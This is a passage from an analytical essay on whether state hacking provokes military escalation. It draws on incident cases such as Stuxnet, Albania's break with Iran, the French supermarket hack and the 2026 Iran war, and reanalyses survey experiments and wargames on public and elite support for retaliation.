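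Many states that hack one another would be dangerous to fight. Pytlak and Mitchell (2016), which Valeriano and Maness also cite, found that the best predictor of cyber conflict between rivals was the presence of nuclear weapons, and that the intensity of the rivalry didn't predict it. If that is right, many incidents in the DCID happened between states that had a strong reason to avoid war whatever the provocation.

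Cases in which a weak state hacked a much stronger one would help separate fear from indifference. The Lonergans' Iranian case comes fairly close, since Iran has no nuclear weapons and the United States could do it enormous damage. They found American hacking but no escalation, which suggests that fear isn't the whole explanation. But this is only one rivalry, and even a weak state can fire missiles at American bases or disrupt shipping. North Korea is a poorer test because it has nuclear weapons.

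The cause of restraint matters because restraint that comes from fear may not last into a crisis. A government that fears retaliation will hold back as long as it expects that to keep the peace. If it comes to believe that the attacker is about to start a war anyway, it has much less to lose by striking. A government that holds back because it doesn't care much about hacked computers has no such reason to change its mind.

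### No record for nuclear command systems

None of these studies reports an intrusion into a system that commands nuclear weapons. With no incidents to count, the 3 ÷ *n* rule gives no upper limit on the rate of escalation, and more data on email thefts would not change that. Governments' tolerance of hacks on their ministries and power companies is weak evidence that they would tolerate this kind of intrusion, because an ordinary hack doesn't threaten the victim's ability to retaliate.

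The gap in the data isn't evidence that these intrusions cause escalation, either. If rivals have been secretly breaking into these systems for years, governments have probably discovered some of the intrusions and tolerated them, which would make hacking less likely to provoke escalation than the public record suggests. If nobody has ever succeeded, no government's restraint has been tested.

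## Crises in which hacking and military force met

Hacking and military force have occurred together in only a few crises. Incident counts can't show whether the hacking caused the force, so we have to look at the cases individually.

### How to tell whether a hack caused the force

Three questions help: which came first, what reason the government gave, and whether it would probably have used force anyway.

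A hack that comes before an air strike may be the opening of an attack a government has already ordered, rather than the cause of it. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American cyber and space operations disrupted Iranian communications and sensors just before the main air strikes. Israel also reportedly had long-standing access to Tehran's traffic cameras, which helped it find and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. These hacks helped the attackers carry out the strikes and gave them no reason to attack, but a dataset containing only dates would still record hacking followed by force.

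A government's stated reason for using force is useful evidence because the government has to justify itself to its allies and the United Nations, and will usually mention any grievance that might persuade them. But the government may also hide a humiliating breach or use a minor hack as an excuse.

The third question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened without the hack. The best clues are whether the two sides were already fighting and whether the site was already on a military target list.

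Whether a hack caused an attack can also be a matter of degree. Suppose that during a war there is a 40% chance that Red will bomb a certain building this week, and that a hack from the building raises this to 50%. If the hack never makes a bombing less likely, it is the deciding cause in (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20% of the cases where Red bombs the building. Between states at peace, the same hack might raise the chance from 0.1% to 1%. Force would still be very unlikely, but the hack would be the deciding cause in 90% of the cases where force was used. An air strike after a hack in peacetime would therefore be much stronger evidence that hacking provokes force than one in the middle of a war.

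### Hacks that drew a response short of force

Stuxnet destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Nobody has traced any Iranian use of force to it, but Iranian hackers flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic, mostly in 2012 and 2013, and wiped about 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi oil company, in August 2012.

The order of events fits retaliation for Stuxnet, but Iran also had newer grievances. The United States and Europe tightened sanctions on its banks and oil exports in 2012, and malware wiped computers in its own oil industry that April. Healey thinks that Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying emboldened Iran and other rivals to match what the United States could do (*The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, Matthews, 2026). Stuxnet is therefore fairly good evidence that hacking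 leads to more hacking, but no evidence that it leads to military force.

Albania's break with Iran is the most severe diplomatic response to a hack so far. In July 2022 hackers knocked out many of the Albanian government's websites and online services. The FBI later found that they had entered the network about 14 months earlier. On 7 September Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. Relations were already bad, because Albania shelters an exiled Iranian opposition group and had expelled Iranian diplomats before. But those disputes had not led to a break, and Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the hack as the reason for this one, so the hack very probably caused it.

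Albania's failure to use force is much weaker evidence, because the country could not realistically have attacked Iran alone. Albania is a NATO member, however, and Rama later said he had considered asking the alliance to invoke Article 5, its promise of collective defence, but decided against it.

France has more options. Overnight on 11 October 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration at more than 700 French retail sites. They switched the equipment to continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50°C, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). Matthews reports fires at 15 or more of the sites and puts the damage at tens of millions of euros, although Xinhua relays an estimate of only several million. In November France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Iran denied. (A second wave hit shops in at least ten other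 European countries, and it is unclear whether the same hackers were responsible.)

France's response is better evidence of restraint than Albania's, because France is a nuclear power with long-range aircraft and missiles and could have used force. The attack did physical damage, and the French government was confident enough to blame Iran publicly. France summoned the Iranian ambassador, promised European sanctions and requested international arrest warrants (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). The foreign minister also warned that France might respond with cyber measures of its own (Irish, 2026, *France summons Iran envoy over supermarket fridge hack, warns of response*). France may yet do more, but its first steps closely resemble those that governments took after NotPetya.

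### The building in Gaza

On 4 May 2019 Israeli jets bombed a building in Gaza that, according to Israel, housed hackers working for Hamas, the Palestinian group that ran the territory. Hamas had just attempted a cyber attack, which Israeli defenders stopped before the jets struck. An Israeli cyber commander said the attack was aimed at "harming the quality of life of Israeli citizens", Gizmodo reported, but Israel gave few other details.

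Many people saw Israel's air strike on Hamas hackers as a precedent. Cimpanu (2019), in *In a first, Israel responds to Hamas hackers with an air strike*, called it a turning point in modern warfare because Israel had used force where states usually hack back. The United States had killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for the Islamic State group, with a drone in 2015, but had taken months to plan the operation. A Hudson Institute article also described Israel's response as a precedent, because it combined cyber defence with force for the first time.

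The law professor Robert Chesney disagreed. In *Crossing a Cyber Rubicon?* (Chesney, 2019), he pointed out that Hamas and its ally Islamic Jihad had launched more than 690 rockets and mortars that weekend, and Israel had carried out about 320 air strikes. An army at war can bomb enemy hackers whether or not they have just attacked, just as it can bomb a parked military vehicle. As an example of a real precedent, Chesney imagined the United States, in peacetime, firing missiles at a Revolutionary Guards building in Tehran after a failed Iranian hack on an American factory. That strike would raise hard questions about whether the hack justified force in self-defence.

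The hack may not have determined when Israel bombed the building. The Strategist's *HamasCyberHQ.exe has been removed* (2019) notes that the Israeli military said only that it had hit a building where Hamas hackers worked, not that the hack had come from there. The building may already have been on the target list, and Israel may have moved it up or reached it next. The commander had also boasted about how easily his unit stopped the hack, which makes it odd to treat it as a reason for extraordinary measures.

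The hack came first, and Israel's announcement linked it to the strike. Carlini, in *Israeli attack against Hamas cyber headquarters in Gaza (2019)*, lists the strike's purpose as retaliation and deterrence. But Israel was carrying out hundreds of air strikes and would have had good reason to bomb the building even without the hack, so Chesney's reading explains the strike more convincingly. Hamas also isn't a state, so the case provides little evidence about how governments treat each other.

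The strike could still become a precedent in another way, because Israel presented it as an instant reply to a hack and so gave other governments an example to cite, a concern raised in The Strategist. Schneier (2019), in *First Physical Retaliation for a Cyberattack*, expected larger countries to carry out more such strikes against smaller powers. Israel bombed another alleged Hamas hacking site in May 2021, according to SecurityWeek, and Iran's cyber headquarters in March 2026. Both times it was already in a larger fight, as we would expect from Chesney's argument.

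### Wars that began for other reasons

In larger wars, the timing of hacking has varied widely. The timings for the first three wars below come from the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

| War | When major hacking began | Main reasons the attacker gave for the war |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | A month before, with a second wave in the last 24 hours | NATO's expansion and the protection of people in eastern Ukraine |
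| Hamas's attack on Israel, October 2023 | 12 minutes after the attack began | Israeli conduct at the al-Aqsa mosque and the occupation |
| Israel's attack on Iran, June 2025 | Nearly a week after the first air strikes | Iran's nuclear programme |
| American and Israeli attack on Iran, February 2026 | Just before the main air strikes | Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and attacks by Iran and its allies |

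Of these, Ukraine had the longest gap between the hacking and the war. But Russia did both the hacking and the invading, and it already had more than 100,000 troops near the border when the hacks took place. The hacks were a sign that an invasion was coming, and Ukraine did not respond to them with force. In June 2025 the air strikes came first, so the hacks that followed, including one on an Iranian bank, can't have caused them.

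Russian cyber operations against Ukraine very probably increased once the invasion began. Microsoft counted more than 237 between the eve of the invasion and April 2022, nearly 40 of them destructive. Its count isn't comparable with the incident datasets, because Microsoft could see attacks on its customers that would never make the news.

Russia's cyber operations apparently didn't become much more severe after it invaded Ukraine. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The cyberwar that never was* found that the operations of the first three months did not differ significantly from those before the invasion. One explanation is that, as the doubters argue, cyber attacks are difficult and their effects brief. But Russia may also have held back to avoid provoking other countries, or its leaders may have preferred disruption and propaganda out of habit. Whatever the reason, the finding fits poorly with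 Healey and Jervis's "Pull Out the Big Guns" scenario, in which governments that expect war use the exploits they have been saving. Russia had little reason to save anything, unless it was holding back its best tools for a war with NATO.

Early in the invasion, people also worried that a hack might spread to a NATO country and draw it into the war. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Schneider relays a US senator's example of an attack on Ukraine's energy system that also cuts off power in Poland. The attack on Viasat's satellite network had a milder effect in Germany, where it disabled remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines but did not stop them from turning. Western governments publicly blamed Russia in May 2022, and NATO did not treat the incident as an armed attack. A hack that left Polish hospitals without power would be a harder test of NATO's restraint.

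More recently, Ukraine seems to have responded to a hack by hacking Russia's emergency alert systems. Reyes (2026), in *Zelensky Confirms Ukraine Hacked Russian Emergency Alert Systems*, reports that somebody had used Ukraine's air-raid app to send false warnings, including of nuclear and chemical attacks. Ukraine was already attacking Russia with drones and missiles, so it is hard to tell whether the false warnings led it to use more force.

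The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) sets out the American case for war with Iran in 2026 and doesn't mention hacking. The US ambassador's list of grievances goes back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979 and includes bombings, attacks by Iran's allies, missiles and the nuclear programme. The president's report to Congress, as Lawfare describes it, and a statement by the State Department's legal adviser in The Jerusalem Post give similar reasons. American leaders would probably have mentioned Iran's attacks on banks and casinos if they had thought these helped to justify a war. They may have had legal reasons not to, since it is easier to argue that a bombing is an armed attack than that a hack is. But the United States had bombed Iran eight months earlier over its nuclear programme, so a new war was quite likely without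 any hacking.

Israel came closest to naming hacking as a reason for force on 4 March, when it bombed Iran's cyber headquarters in Tehran. RANE (2026) reports that Israeli officials wanted to weaken Iran's ability to carry out cyber operations and coordinate attacks. Miller's *Israel says it knocked out Iran's cyber warfare headquarters* reports that the building stood in a compound of military sites that Israel hit together. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) had reported that Iran's hackers were playing no meaningful role in the war. Israel therefore probably bombed the headquarters to destroy a capability it feared, rather than to retaliate for a particular hack.

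Iran attacked computers with physical weapons too. Its drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March. Iranian media linked the Bahrain strike to the centres' support for enemy military and intelligence activity. The US military uses Amazon's systems for some of its work, including running the AI model Claude (Fortune, 2026). It is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati centres on purpose, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. In April the Revolutionary Guards claimed further strikes on Amazon and Oracle centres, and called them a response to the killing of Iranians (IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*). Dubai denied that Iran had hit the Oracle centre (China Daily, 2026). "Intelligence activity" could include hacking, but Iran didn't give any hack as its reason.

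In late July, during the war, hackers got into dozens of municipal water systems in Minnesota. American authorities thought the attack probably came from Tehran (Combs, *Trump blames 'incompetence', not Iran, for Minnesota water system hack*, 2026), but Trump blamed the state's Democratic governor (ABC News, *Trump blames Minnesota governor, not Iran, for cyberattacks*, 2026). By 1 August, investigators were looking at incidents in at least seven states. Officials had not settled on a culprit, but they said the water was safe (Ynet, *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems*, 2026).

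Trump could have used the water hacks to justify heavier bombing of Iran, but he used them against a domestic opponent instead. This supports the doubters' view that uncertainty about who carried out a hack leaves leaders free to ignore it. He might have responded differently if the water had poisoned someone.

Military force has also led to hacking in this war. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, said it had broken into Californian water utilities in revenge for American air strikes that destroyed reservoirs in southern Iran (Kanchwala, *Iran-Linked Hackers Claim Breach of California Water Systems*). No utility has confirmed the breach.

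### Hacking in place of force

None of these wars supports the claim that hacking can substitute for force, because the attackers used both. The best evidence for that claim comes from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying the deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The same day, US Cyber Command hacked Iranian systems, reportedly including a database that the Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

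This is a rare case in which force was clearly a real option. But Trump might well have cancelled the air strikes even without a cyber option. He said he cancelled them because of the expected deaths, which would have been the same either way. American newspapers reported that the hack had been in preparation for weeks, since before Iran shot down the drone, so it may have been meant to accompany whatever else he chose. Four days later he imposed sanctions on Khamenei, which could have served as the response by themselves. The hack probably made it easier for Trump to cancel the strikes, but it may not have been necessary.

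Iran's telecommunications minister said that American cyber attacks had failed, and Iran did not publicly treat the hack as a reason to use force. In September, after an attack on Saudi oil facilities that Washington blamed on Iran, the United States reportedly hacked Iran again but did not bomb it. In December, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia within a week and killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani days later. States may be much more willing to accept hacking as a substitute for force when the provocation has killed nobody.

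Stuxnet may also have been a substitute for force. According to the journalist David Sanger, American officials hoped it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Israel held off for about 15 years, until it bombed Natanz in June 2025, but American pressure, the difficulty of the mission and the 2015 nuclear deal could also explain the delay.

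## What survey experiments show about support for retaliation

Trump may have dismissed the hacking of American water systems because the water was safe, because the culprit was uncertain, or because it was a cyberattack rather than a bombing. A single case can't show which reason mattered. Survey experiments can separate them, at least among respondents.

Researchers mostly use two designs. In a vignette experiment, each participant reads or watches one short account of an attack, and researchers randomly vary a few details. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary many details at once, such as the culprit, the target and the number of deaths. Each participant usually judges several cases or chooses between pairs of them. Researchers can then estimate how much each detail matters on average across different combinations of the others.

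The findings seem to conflict. Some researchers find that people react to the means of an attack, others find that they react to its damage, and others to its secrecy. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers varied different things and gave participants different responses to choose from.

### When a hack and a bomb do the same damage

In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people's support for retaliation depends only on the damage an attack does. According to Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), people were less likely to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. Kreps and Schneider describe this as a firebreak, a threshold between kinds of weapon that people are reluctant to cross, whatever the damage done. A firebreak would help to explain why governments tolerate hacking. It would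 also still restrain retaliation if hacking became more destructive, when the doubters' argument about weak effects would no longer apply.

Support for a military strike also depends on the type of weapon used. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in January 2023 with 1,046 American adults. The experiment varied the weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the strike's effectiveness. Casualties had the largest effect on support. But when casualties and effectiveness were the same, participants had a clear order of preference: cyber attacks, conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they liked to one that was more effective or less lethal.

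This public preference makes it easier for a leader to hack a rival instead of bombing it. It also makes it easier to hack targets that would be too dangerous to bomb, which is what Healey and Jervis fear.

Researchers also polled 2,500 Americans about a real case of espionage, the SolarWinds intrusion, soon after its discovery in December 2020. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, reports that 42% preferred an offensive response, either by hacking or by physical force, and another 42% preferred sanctions. When the researchers described a hypothetical "physical, in-person attack", sponsored by Russia, in which the attackers stole large amounts of personal data, more than two-thirds of participants wanted an offensive response.

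The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the means of theft, because one theft was real and the other invented, and the second question used the word "attack". The figures also don't quite match, since the breakdown by sex adds up to 59% of men and 40% of women wanting an offensive response to SolarWinds, which would put the total nearer to half than to the reported 42%. Either way, people were less eager to retaliate for the hack. But a quarter of the men and 13% of the women preferred a physical attack on Russia, a nuclear power, in response to what most experts regard as ordinary spying.

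### Deaths and money

Several studies find that support for retaliation depends heavily on the damage a cyber attack causes. Kreps and Das found in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* that support for air strikes was much higher when an attack caused American casualties than when it had only economic consequences. Agreement between Democrats and Republicans about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it raised support for more kinds of retaliation.

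Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, varied the means of attack and the type of damage separately. They recruited 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, 1,848 of them for the main experiment. Four groups watched a realistic television report of a terrorist attack on a railway. The attackers were either hackers or conventional terrorists, and they either derailed a train, killing seven passengers, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. A fifth group saw no report. Everyone then rated their support for various kinds of retaliation from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the ratings for cyber strikes and missile strikes.

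Shandler and his co-authors found that a lethal hack produced as much support for retaliation as a lethal conventional attack. Support was lowest after a hack that only stole money, about 0.4 points lower than after the lethal conventional attack. They conclude that cyber terrorism has to cross a "lethality threshold" before people react to it as they do to conventional terrorism.

A difference of 0.4 points on this scale is modest. Support for retaliation rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each point to the right on a seven-point scale of political views, so the difference between the two attacks was about as large as the difference between participants one or two points apart politically. The difference between the attacks also came mainly from the British and Israeli participants. Among Americans, support for retaliation didn't differ between those who saw a report and those who saw none.

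People who saw no report wanted retaliation just as much as those who saw a report of a lethal attack. In a follow-up survey of 737 people, Shandler and colleagues found that people who have no details imagine an attack with many deaths. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learning a hack killed nobody reduces support for retaliation than that learning of deaths increases it.

The researchers also tested whether anger, anxiety or a sense of threat leads people to support retaliation, and they favour anger as the explanation. By their estimate, the anger caused by the report had a small effect, adding about 0.10 points of support after a cyber attack and 0.11 after a conventional one. They assigned the news reports at random but couldn't do the same with anger, so some other trait might make people both angrier and more supportive of missile strikes. If anger does matter, the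 result supports Schneider's suggestion that a slow investigation gives officials time to cool down.

In a conjoint experiment reported in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans generally wanted to answer hacking with hacking, but supported harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage increased. This support rose gradually, with no clear threshold between mild and severe attacks. Participants were harsher towards terrorist groups and state agencies than towards individuals and civilian hackers. The attackers' motive and choice of target mattered less, according to Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*.

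Leal and Musgrave's participants thought billions of dollars in economic damage warranted the same retaliation as several deaths. Yet governments responded to NotPetya, which cost companies billions, with only statements and limited sanctions. Either those governments were more restrained than the American public would have been, or they would also have responded mildly to a hack that killed several people.

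People worry less about stolen secrets than about damaged infrastructure, even if they can imagine retaliating for economic damage. In a 2017 poll described in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats*, 43% of Americans were concerned about damage to infrastructure and 22% about the theft of classified government information. These figures measure worry, not support for retaliation, but they fit the idea that people tolerate espionage more readily than sabotage.

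### Doubt and delay

Hedgecock and Sukin think both sides of this debate have overlooked secrecy. In a vignette experiment, they varied whether an attack was physical or digital, how much harm it did, and how quickly and confidently the victim identified the attacker. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and secrecy had the largest effect. For both physical and digital attacks, people were less supportive if identifying the attacker took a long time or if the identification was uncertain. The public's apparent tolerance of hacking may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of tracing it.

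Their finding on damage contradicts the studies above. People may have considered even the mildest attack in the experiment serious enough to deserve a response. Damage may also affect how harshly people want a country to retaliate, which an experiment that measures only support for retaliation would miss.

Jardine, Porter and Shandler estimate that a government needs to be about 60% certain who was behind a cyberattack to win public support for retaliation, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). For their study, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), they asked 2,025 Americans to compare pairs of scenarios. In a typical pair, intelligence agencies were 70% certain that China had hacked the United States, or 40% certain that the United Kingdom had. Participants then chose whether to retaliate and against which country.

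If the government is exactly 60% certain whenever it acts, and its estimates are accurate, it will retaliate against the wrong country four times in ten. The threshold also depends on the suspect. When the government was 50% sure, participants were more inclined to retaliate against China than against England. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to whether the suspect was an ally or a rival.

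A hostile country warrants more suspicion than a friendly one, but a good intelligence estimate already takes that hostility into account. People who demand less certainty before retaliating against China may therefore be counting it twice. They could also believe that punishing China does more to prevent future attacks. Whatever the reason, this bias would make Lin's catalytic escalation easier.

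### Cadets who escalate more but use less force

Secrecy might also make people more willing to retaliate, because a victim that never retaliates for deniable attacks invites more of them. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested this on 735 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet read about a cyber or armed attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose one of eight responses. They could use physical force, a cyber operation or sanctions against either a state or the insurgents, denounce the attack, or do nothing.

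Sukin and Hedgecock treat hacking and the use of insurgents as two ways for a state to make an attack deniable. By their definition of escalation, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyber attack, compared with 5.0% after an armed one. Cadets also escalated more often after attacks by insurgents (27.5%) than after attacks by the Iranian army (13.5%). But they chose milder retaliation when the attack was more deniable. When the Iranian army was responsible, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran, compared with 7% when the Iranian-sponsored group was responsible, even though 71% of the cadets who read the latter version thought the group had strong ties to Iran. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense.

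The gap between 40.7% and 5.0% depends heavily on how the study defines escalation. It counts physical force as escalation if it follows a cyber attack, but as a proportional response if it follows an armed attack by the same kind of opponent. Cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army couldn't choose a response that counted as escalation, because the most extreme option was a physical attack on a state.

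Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that cadets who picked responses at random would also seem to escalate more after cyber attacks than after armed ones, so they compare the real answers with random choices. For attacks by the Iranian-sponsored group, random choices would produce escalation 43% of the time after a cyber attack and 29% of the time after an armed one, a gap of 14 points. The real figures were 54% and 9%, a gap of 45 points, so the list of available responses can explain some of the difference but not most of it.

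A simpler question is how many cadets wanted to use physical force. The answer follows from two of Sukin and Hedgecock's regressions, which estimate the effect of each detail in the story while adjusting for the cadets' backgrounds and opinions:

- Reading about a cyber attack instead of an armed one raised the share of cadets who chose any military response, physical or cyber, by about 6 percentage points. This could easily be chance.
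- It raised the share who chose a cyber response by about 32 points.

Both regressions use the same cadets and the same adjustments, so we can subtract one result from the other. The difference implies that the share who chose physical force was about 27 points lower after a cyber attack than after an armed attack. About a third of cadets chose physical force after a cyber attack, so roughly 60% chose it after an armed attack. Cadets who read about a cyber attack therefore "escalated" eight times as often as those who read about an armed attack, but they were much less likely to choose physical force.

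The risk of war depends more on how much force a victim uses than on how many steps it climbs to reach that level. Judged by the amount of force, the cadets' choices support Kreps and Schneider's firebreak, but a third of the cadets crossed it when the cyber attack caused casualties.

The experiment provides less evidence about why the cadets held back. In every version, the cadets learned who had attacked, so switching from an armed attack to a cyber attack may have changed only the means. The cadets may have found the cyber attack more deniable, or they may have preferred to retaliate in kind. The comparison between the Iranian army and its proxy is better evidence about deniability, because both use the same means of attack.

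### How the results fit together

Whether a study can detect a firebreak depends on how it treats damage.

| Study | How it treats damage | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Schneider | Same damage from hacks and physical attacks | Less support for retaliation after a hack |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | Same casualties in every version | Less physical force after a hack, but about as much military retaliation overall |
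| Shandler and colleagues | Varies separately from the means | Hacks provoke less support only if nobody dies |
| Hedgecock and Sukin | Varies separately from the means | Support is high at every scale, and lower if the attack is secretive |
| Kreps and Das | Varies, but all the attacks are hacks | Casualties greatly increase support for air strikes |
| Leal and Musgrave | Varies, but all the attacks are hacks | Harsher retaliation as damage increases |

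Studies that describe only hacks to participants can show that damage matters, but not whether a bomb with the same effects would have provoked people more. The other four studies can show this, though the results of two seem to conflict on lethal attacks. Shandler's participants wanted as much retaliation for a lethal hack as for a lethal conventional attack, while the cadets were much more reluctant to use physical force after a lethal hack.

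The most likely explanation is that Shandler's team averaged support for cyber strikes with support for missile strikes. If a lethal hack slightly raises support for hacking back and slightly lowers support for missile strikes, the average would hardly change and the experiment wouldn't detect the firebreak. The cadets' responses fit this pattern. About as many wanted a military response to a cyber attack as to an armed one, but more chose hacking after the cyber attack.

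On this reading, the damage mainly affects how severely people want to punish an attacker, the means of attack affects which weapon they want to use in response, and secrecy affects whether they are willing to punish a particular suspect at all. All three would have encouraged restraint in most real incidents, which killed nobody and left some doubt about the culprit. A hack that killed many people and had an obvious culprit would remove two of these three reasons for restraint, but the incident datasets contain no such case.

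### Whether the option of hacking calms people down

Jensen and Valeriano's claim that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis rests partly on another survey experiment. Between December 2018 and January 2019, the polling company YouGov asked about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel to advise an imaginary country, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons and were fighting over territory. In half the versions, the crisis involved a cyber incident. In half, participants could choose cyber operations as part of their response. Participants recommended that Green de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate.

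Jensen and Valeriano report a highly significant chi-square statistic of 108.6, but it reflects differences between countries and doesn't test whether cyber options made a difference. A chi-square test measures how far the numbers in a table differ from what we would expect if its rows and columns were unrelated. They give the same statistic for a table that separates the four versions of the crisis and for one that compares only the three countries, and the country totals alone are enough to reproduce it. In those totals, 15.8% of Russians recommended escalation, compared with 9.9% of Americans and 5.5% of Israelis.

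Adding up their published figures across the three countries gives the relevant comparison:

| Recommendation | With cyber options | Without cyber options |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 688 (46.0%) | 680 (45.4%) |
| Respond proportionally | 651 (43.5%) | 663 (44.3%) |
| Escalate | 156 (10.4%) | 155 (10.3%) |

The chi-square statistic for this table is about 0.16. If cyber options made no difference, chance would produce a larger gap about 92% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for their effect on escalation runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points. A cyber incident at the start of the crisis made no visible difference either, with 10.5% recommending escalation with one and 10.3% without.

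This is good evidence that having cyber options doesn't make ordinary people much more aggressive, at least in their first move, but it isn't evidence that these options calm people down. Jensen and Valeriano point out that Russians chose to de-escalate more often with cyber options (53%) than without them (49%). Israelis did so less often with them (45%) than without (49%), and both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

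They also suggest that cyber options replaced shows of military force among Americans. Across the three countries, 37% of people who wanted a proportional response chose a show of force when they had no cyber options, and 24% did when they had some. But support for sanctions on individuals also fell from 37% to 24%. Adding options tends to reduce support for all the existing ones, so the survey doesn't show that hacking replaces force in particular.

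Among participants who escalated and had cyber options, 24 of 77 Russians and 8 of 54 Americans chose to attack the rival's nuclear command and control systems. These samples are too small to support strong conclusions about either country. But they show that some people are willing to attack the systems that nuclear strategists most want to protect, perhaps because they don't understand the danger.

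### Whether publics and cadets can stand in for leaders

Survey respondents don't have a president's advisers, secret intelligence or responsibility for the consequences. Their answers can still provide some evidence of how presidents would act, provided that leaders reason in similar ways to respondents or consider what voters want.

Some evidence suggests that leaders and ordinary people reason alike. In a 2022 article, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and members of the public. He concluded that scholars overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from the groups' make-up rather than from elites' expertise. His comparison covered political decisions in general, so it supports the findings on hacking only indirectly.

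One result on secrecy has a parallel among political elites. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, which found that elites in the United States, Singapore and India considered both how visible a military action was and how much harm it did when judging its intensity. Leaders may therefore also find a hidden attack less provocative than an open one with the same effects.

Cadets are probably closer to military officers than to presidents. Research by Tyler Jost and colleagues found that both cadets and officers are more hawkish than civilians. In the West Point survey, 61.5% of cadets agreed that anyone who kills Americans deserves to die. A larger share of cadets than of civilian officials would therefore probably use physical force after a cyber attack. The difference between cadets' reactions to a cyber attack and an armed attack is more likely to hold for civilian officials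 too, because hawkishness should raise support for force in both cases. Experience may make officers more careful than cadets. In a wargame at the US Naval War College, officers were cautious about cyber operations because they feared retaliation.

After SolarWinds, politicians sounded more hawkish than voters. Politicians in both parties called for retaliation, and Biden, then president-elect, promised to impose "substantial costs". But in April 2021 he imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats, which was close to what much of the public had wanted. A survey of politicians in December 2020 would have suggested a harsher response than the one Biden announced.

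Public opinion can also influence leaders who don't share it. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which high-level politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing polls, and military officers became warier of recommending force when the public opposed it. Marks (2019), writing in *The Cybersecurity 202*, expects American voters to press their leaders to keep cyber conflicts under control. That seems reasonable for hacks that only steal data or money, but after a lethal hack the same voters might press for air strikes.

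Ryan Shandler, who co-wrote two of the studies above, argues that a leader under such pressure could use a cyber operation to satisfy the public while avoiding military force. But this would work only if the public knew about the operation.

Voters can't pressure leaders over an intrusion they never hear about. If technicians found malware in a missile-warning network, the government would probably keep it secret, and a few officials would decide what to do, perhaps within hours. Their fear of losing control of the country's missiles would matter far more than public opinion, and none of these experiments puts participants in the officials' position.

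## What wargames show, including games with nuclear command systems

Wargames can cover a crisis on the brink of nuclear war and a cyber operation against nuclear command systems, neither of which appears in the incident datasets. In most games, players have been about as restrained over hacking as real governments. Players were much bolder in a game that gave them a way to disable the enemy's nuclear forces.

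### Games in which players left cyber attacks unanswered

Between 2011 and 2016 the US Naval War College ran six large games, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. Schneider, in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, found that in five of the games players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch cyber attacks.

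Players also left the enemy's cyber attacks unanswered in all six games. Some were enormous, up to what Schneider calls "nuclear effects in allied countries". The organisers told the players who was responsible, so doubt about the culprit can't explain their restraint. One player said a cyber attack was "different psychologically". This evidence supports Kreps and Schneider's firebreak and comes from people much closer to real decisions than most survey respondents are.

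Six games are too few to show that retaliation is rare, though. If players had a 39% chance of retaliating in each game, six games in a row without retaliation would still happen 5% of the time. The crises also turned into armed conflict, and a team that was already bombing the enemy may have seen no need to respond separately to the enemy's hacking.

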